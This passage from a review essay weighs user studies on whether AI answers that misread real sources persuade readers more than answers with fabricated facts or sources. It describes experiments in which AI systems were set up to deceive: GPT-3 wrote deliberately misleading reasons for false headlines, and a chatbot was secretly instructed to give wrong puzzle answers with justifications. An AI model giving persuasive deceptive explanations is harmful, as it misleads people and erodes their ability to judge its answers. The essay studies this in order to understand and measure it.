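Both answers remained in the main experiment, in which some people saw links and others did not. The links made no significant difference to trust in the vaccine answer, but they increased trust in the inflation answer, even though one of them led to an article about the opposite problem. The inflation answer was only one of nine, and its other links may have been sound, but it is the closest any of these experiments came to testing how a real source misused by an AI system affects readers' trust.

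## Does invented reasoning look more credible than invented facts?

Li and Aral's inflation answer suggests that a misused source can make an answer look more trustworthy. It doesn't show that invented reasoning looks more credible than invented facts, because nobody saw the same answer with an invented source for comparison.

Looking more credible could mean that invented reasoning survives checks more often, or that it convinces more of the people who don't check. An error can do one without the other. For example, a striking invented statistic may convince readers until they look it up. A dull, technical misreading may convince few people at first glance but still pass every check they make.

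### What it costs to check

Readers can often look up a source or a fact without knowing the field, but to check an inference they have to read the source and redo the reasoning. In law or medicine they also have to know what else might apply, such as a later ruling or a different normal range for children. This extra work is the main reason to expect misreadings of real sources to go unnoticed. It is also why Magesh and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that such misreadings may be more dangerous than invented cases.

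Software also has difficulty checking reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that checks the factual steps in a model's written reasoning by searching the web. A web search can't check in the same way whether one step follows from the one before it.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers. Five cite sources that don't exist, 15 misread real sources and 80 are right. A reader who only checks that the sources exist rejects the first five. Of the 95 answers that pass her check, 15, or 16%, are wrong.

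In general, if f is the share of answers with a fabricated source and m is the share that misread a real one, the share of wrong answers after this check is:

m ÷ (1 − f)

The check has reduced the error rate only from 20% to 16%, so the reader should be slightly more confident in each remaining answer, at 84% instead of 80%. If she treats a working citation as near proof, she will be more overconfident than she was before she checked. If 15 sources were fabricated and five misread, instead of the reverse, the same check would cut the error rate from 20% to 6%. The check is therefore more useful with assistants that mostly invent their sources than with those that search.

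The problem is worse because checking an answer's analysis takes longer than checking that its sources exist. Suppose it takes half a minute to confirm that a source exists and ten minutes to read it and compare it with the answer. Confirming all 100 sources takes 50 minutes, or ten minutes for each error found. Reading the remaining 95 takes nearly 16 hours, or about an hour per error, even if the reader catches every one. A busy person therefore has good reason to stop after confirming that the sources exist.

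The argument is weaker for fabricated facts than for fabricated sources. If the chatbot links to the town's real fee page but invents a permit fee of 90 euros, the fee also passes the quick check that the page exists. The reader has to open the page to catch the error, although finding a number there is usually easier than judging an inference. Sometimes reasoning is easier to check than a fact, since anyone can redo a subtraction, while an invented remark from a private meeting may be impossible to look up.

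An experiment from August 2024 gives some idea of whether people still believe a wrong answer after opening its sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. (Kim also led the earlier experiment with Copilot.) Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong on half the questions. Half the answers came with three links to real, relevant pages, which were generally accurate even when Theta was wrong. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

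Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened at least one link and 24% of the time if they didn't. Across all questions, people who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on the question, about twice as long as those who didn't.

Some people who opened a page may not have read it, and those who chose to click may have differed from those who didn't. The experiment also had no fabricated sources, so it can't show that readers would have caught fabricated ones more often. But it does show that readers often still accept a wrong answer when a real, relevant page is linked beside it, even after they open the page.

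### Do reasons make a wrong answer more convincing?

Readers who don't check sources can judge an answer only by its text, and longer text seems to reassure them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam-style or trivia questions. Each person saw 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

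Short explanations made people more confident than no explanation, and long ones made them more confident still. To find out whether explanations also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured there being no real difference.

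Most participants lacked the knowledge to redo the reasoning. When they replaced the model's answer to a multiple-choice question with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. This supports the argument that a reader needs to know the field to check an inference. It doesn't show that reasoning persuades more than facts do, because a longer explanation usually contains more of both.

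Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied whether Theta gave an explanation. The table shows how often participants agreed with its answers.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Links only | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation only | 78% | 83% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

People agreed more with unsupported answers when Theta was wrong because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers but lowered it with wrong ones, even though links had increased stated trust in other experiments.

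Participants also rated the quality of each answer's justification on a scale from 1 to 7. Without links, ChatGPT's explanations averaged almost the same rating for wrong answers (5.51) as for right ones (5.52). With links, the averages were 5.44 and 5.99, so the sources helped people distinguish good explanations from bad.

Explanations can strengthen false beliefs as well. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. About half of the labels were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the labels, while the other also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an older language model.

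A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons to the label raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. In one case, GPT-3 defended a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a nationwide bus tour for a campaign with a different name. The details make the answer sound researched, but a bus tour wouldn't prove that anyone had announced the event.

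The paper's title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. Ratings moved further after deceptive explanations, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but the registered plan did not include this comparison. The comparison may also be unfair to honest explanations, because someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to move when the AI agrees and a lot when it disagrees. The project page for MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* lists another paper whose title calls deceptive AI systems that explain themselves "just as convincing", not more so. It is safer to conclude that a wrong answer is more persuasive with reasons than without them.

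These experiments compare explained answers with unexplained ones. The explanations could contain false facts, false inferences or both, so the experiments don't compare one kind of error with the other.

### Accepting an answer that is easy to test

If people miss bad reasoning only because checking it takes effort, they should catch it when they can check it in seconds. Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that can be checked this quickly in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, adapting them from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but they can check that answer without a source or special training. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

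In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third of them worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short justification. Participants with the chatbot used it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

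| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to answer correctly | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to answer wrongly | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of working out an answer oneself. The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people without it also got more than half of their answers wrong, and many of them had probably fallen for the same tempting answer. The 14-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of what it told them was wrong.

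Following the chatbot may have been reasonable at first. Participants in this experiment didn't learn whether each answer was right, and someone who had found ChatGPT reliable would expect it to solve a simple puzzle. The researchers accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Their third experiment matters here because it paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. People then gained more from the chatbot's correct answers and seem to have followed its wrong ones somewhat less often, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Across the three experiments, which had 1,372 participants in total, neither time pressure nor rewards and feedback removed the pattern.

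The results show that a wrong answer with a short justification can mislead people who could have tested it themselves. The effort of checking can't fully explain this, since these checks were easy. The results also don't show that the justification was what misled them, because no group received the wrong answers without one.

Wrong facts can mislead people just as much. In Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment, people whose AI tool tended to give a wrong measurement were only about half as likely to choose correctly as those with ordinary search, a drop much larger than 14 points. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the results offer no sign that people accept false reasoning more readily than false facts.

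### Bad logic can give an answer away

There is a good argument that visible reasoning should make errors easier to catch, because readers might spot a contradiction in an explanation but have nothing to examine in a bare "yes". One of Theta's wrong answers included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The same answer also included populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Those figures put Brazil's share at about half, so a reader could reject the answer without opening a link.

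The Brazil answer is a clear case of invented reasoning, since its conclusion doesn't follow from its own figures. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. In this experiment, the most visible reasoning errors were less persuasive than the other errors.

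But 70% is still high, and about the same as the 73% for wrong answers with no explanation at all. Kim and colleagues' figures also allow an estimate of how often explanations would have to contradict themselves to be useful as a warning. If s is the share of wrong answers whose explanations contain a visible contradiction, explanations reduce agreement with wrong answers overall when:

69.7 × s + 83.3 × (1 − s) < 73.2

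This is true when s is above about 74%, but in the experiment s was 25%. The estimate is rough because the researchers didn't create the contradictions deliberately, and the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Asking the assistant more than once may also expose contradictions. In a small preliminary study, one participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, asked three more questions and reached the right answer.

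Contradictions are only one kind of bad logic. An explanation can be consistent and still fail to support its conclusion, as with the bus tour. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the headline study, tested whether people notice. The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's label was true, and as invalid if it would not. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid. (One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the minus sign and the heading both indicate a decrease.)

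This is the most direct evidence that bad reasoning can be less convincing than good reasoning from the same kind of system, but it is fragile. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were for different headlines. About half of the 28 headlines were false, which would leave roughly seven invalid explanations and seven valid ones for the result on false headlines. Some other difference between the two groups of headlines could have produced that result.

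The result for true headlines doesn't support the idea that people generally recognise an argument that doesn't follow. The AI argued that these headlines were false, so readers who saw through an invalid argument should have believed the headline more. The estimate was again negative, at −0.31, which would mean that they believed it less, though it isn't statistically significant.

Experts might do better, and might spot a bad inference faster than a wrong date. If an assistant dates a Supreme Court case to 2013 instead of 2014, the wrong year looks as plausible as the right one, and few lawyers would catch the error without looking it up. But a lawyer who regularly handles repayment to fraud victims would probably question the claim about *Robers* without looking anything up, because it contradicts the rule she uses.

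None of these experiments recruited experts and compared the two kinds of error, so the argument remains untested. Results on individual differences are mixed. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the headline study, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. But those people weren't necessarily experts, and participants rated their knowledge after judging the headline, so their belief in it may have influenced the rating.

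An expert who knows the general rule may also miss an exception. The wrong reply about the shed doesn't contradict itself, and its first sentence matches what many people in the building trade would expect.

### Missing steps and invented details

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of error. The researchers used 400 everyday moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text. A model had explained, step by step, why the behaviour shown was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and damaged each of the others by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction, or adding a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text.

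Each of the 800 participants saw one scenario with one explanation, then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments. Because nobody saw more than one explanation, finding an error in one couldn't make a participant more suspicious of the next.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) | Missed the error and still relied on the system |
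|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 | 13.0% |

In the last column, relying on the system means giving a score of at least 5 out of 7 for either agreement or trust.

Some readers reported errors in intact explanations, so part of each detection rate must come from general suspicion. Compared with intact explanations, a missing step raised reports of an error by about 24 percentage points, an invented detail by 51 and a contradiction by 54. The last two increases are too close to tell apart.

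"Invented reasoning" therefore seems too broad a category for a single answer. Readers caught contradictions about as often as invented details, but they overlooked most of the missing steps. Park and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The wrong reply about the shed is an omission, as are many of the legal and medical errors in which a real rule or finding appears without its limits.

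Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to AI search. Participants had the picture and the text in front of them, so they could spot an invented detail by looking. Someone who reads a cited answer usually hasn't seen the source and may be unable to tell an invented detail from a real one, so the gap between invented details and missing steps could shrink or disappear. The explanations also concerned moral judgments, without retrieved documents or citations, and some participants may have reasonably assumed that a missing step was too obvious to mention, rather than failed to check for it.

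Tone also affected how many readers reported an error. When the researchers added phrases such as "it is evident that", 40.5% of readers reported one, compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% for versions with words such as "might" and "perhaps". Trust and agreement hardly changed. If assistants tend to state misread rules more confidently than invented facts, tone alone could make invented reasoning look more credible, but none of these studies measured whether assistants do this.

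When the team gave the same explanations to language models, omissions were again the hardest error to detect. A model found 31% of the omissions when simply asked to find errors, and 79% when given a description of each type of error. It wrongly flagged 20% of the intact explanations in both cases. Instructions that focused on omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model then flagged half of the intact explanations. A similar prompt for human readers, such as "Does this rule have an exception?", would be worth testing.

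### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have given readers the same wrong conclusion, supported by invented facts in one version and by invented reasoning from a real source in another, though one would not be hard to design. Such a study may exist, since researchers in law, medicine, psychology and computer science all publish on the subject but use different terms for it.

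Most importantly, the wrong answers should differ only in how they go wrong, with the same conclusion, length, tone and number of links. The shed example could supply one set of answers.

| Version | Reply | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "No. Section 4 exempts sheds that stand for fewer than 30 days, and yours will stand for 21." | – |
| Fabricated source | "Yes. Section 19 requires a permit for sheds of more than 10 square metres, and yours is 12." | The code has no section 19 |
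| Fabricated fact | "Yes. Section 4 exempts only sheds that stand for fewer than 10 days, and yours will stand for 21." | Section 4 gives a limit of 30 days |
| Fabricated analysis | "Yes. Section 4 requires a permit for sheds of more than 10 square metres, and yours is 12." | The exception in section 4 covers her shed |

The experiment would need many such sets, from several fields, so that the result didn't depend on a few unusual questions. It should also include analysis errors other than omissions, such as a party's argument reported as the court's ruling, or two true findings that don't support the conclusion drawn from them. Otherwise it would test only omissions, which Park and colleagues already found hard to detect.

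To test separately whether an error convinces readers and whether it still convinces them after they check the source, the researchers would randomly assign readers to two groups. One group would see the answers without links and rate how likely they were to be right. The other would have to open the cited source before deciding, and the researchers would record what they read, how long they took and whether they changed their minds. Requiring this whole group to open the source would avoid a problem in the existing studies, where people chose for themselves whether to check. The researchers would also include correct answers, to measure how often readers in each group reject a sound answer out of general suspicion.

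A rough calculation gives the size. Let p and q be the shares of readers who accept two versions of an answer. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the number of readers for each version is about:

n = 7.84 × [p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 384 judgments per group. Four versions and two conditions make eight groups, so the study would need roughly 3,100 people if each judges one answer. Online panels can supply that many members of the public. Finding as many lawyers or doctors would be much harder, so a study of experts would probably have to show each person several answers.

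Researchers who show people several answers must decide how many should be wrong. In the experiments with Theta, the headlines and the puzzles, about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who see that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be with an assistant that is usually right. A realistic study would make perhaps one answer in ten wrong, but it would need far more judgments to collect enough errors.

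If readers without links accepted the fabricated analysis more often than the fabricated fact, that would support the claim that invented reasoning is more persuasive. If the gap appeared only among readers who had opened the source, invented reasoning would have the advantage because it is harder to check. If experts rejected the fabricated analysis more often than the fabricated fact while the public did the opposite, the argument from effort and the case against it would each be right about a different group of readers.
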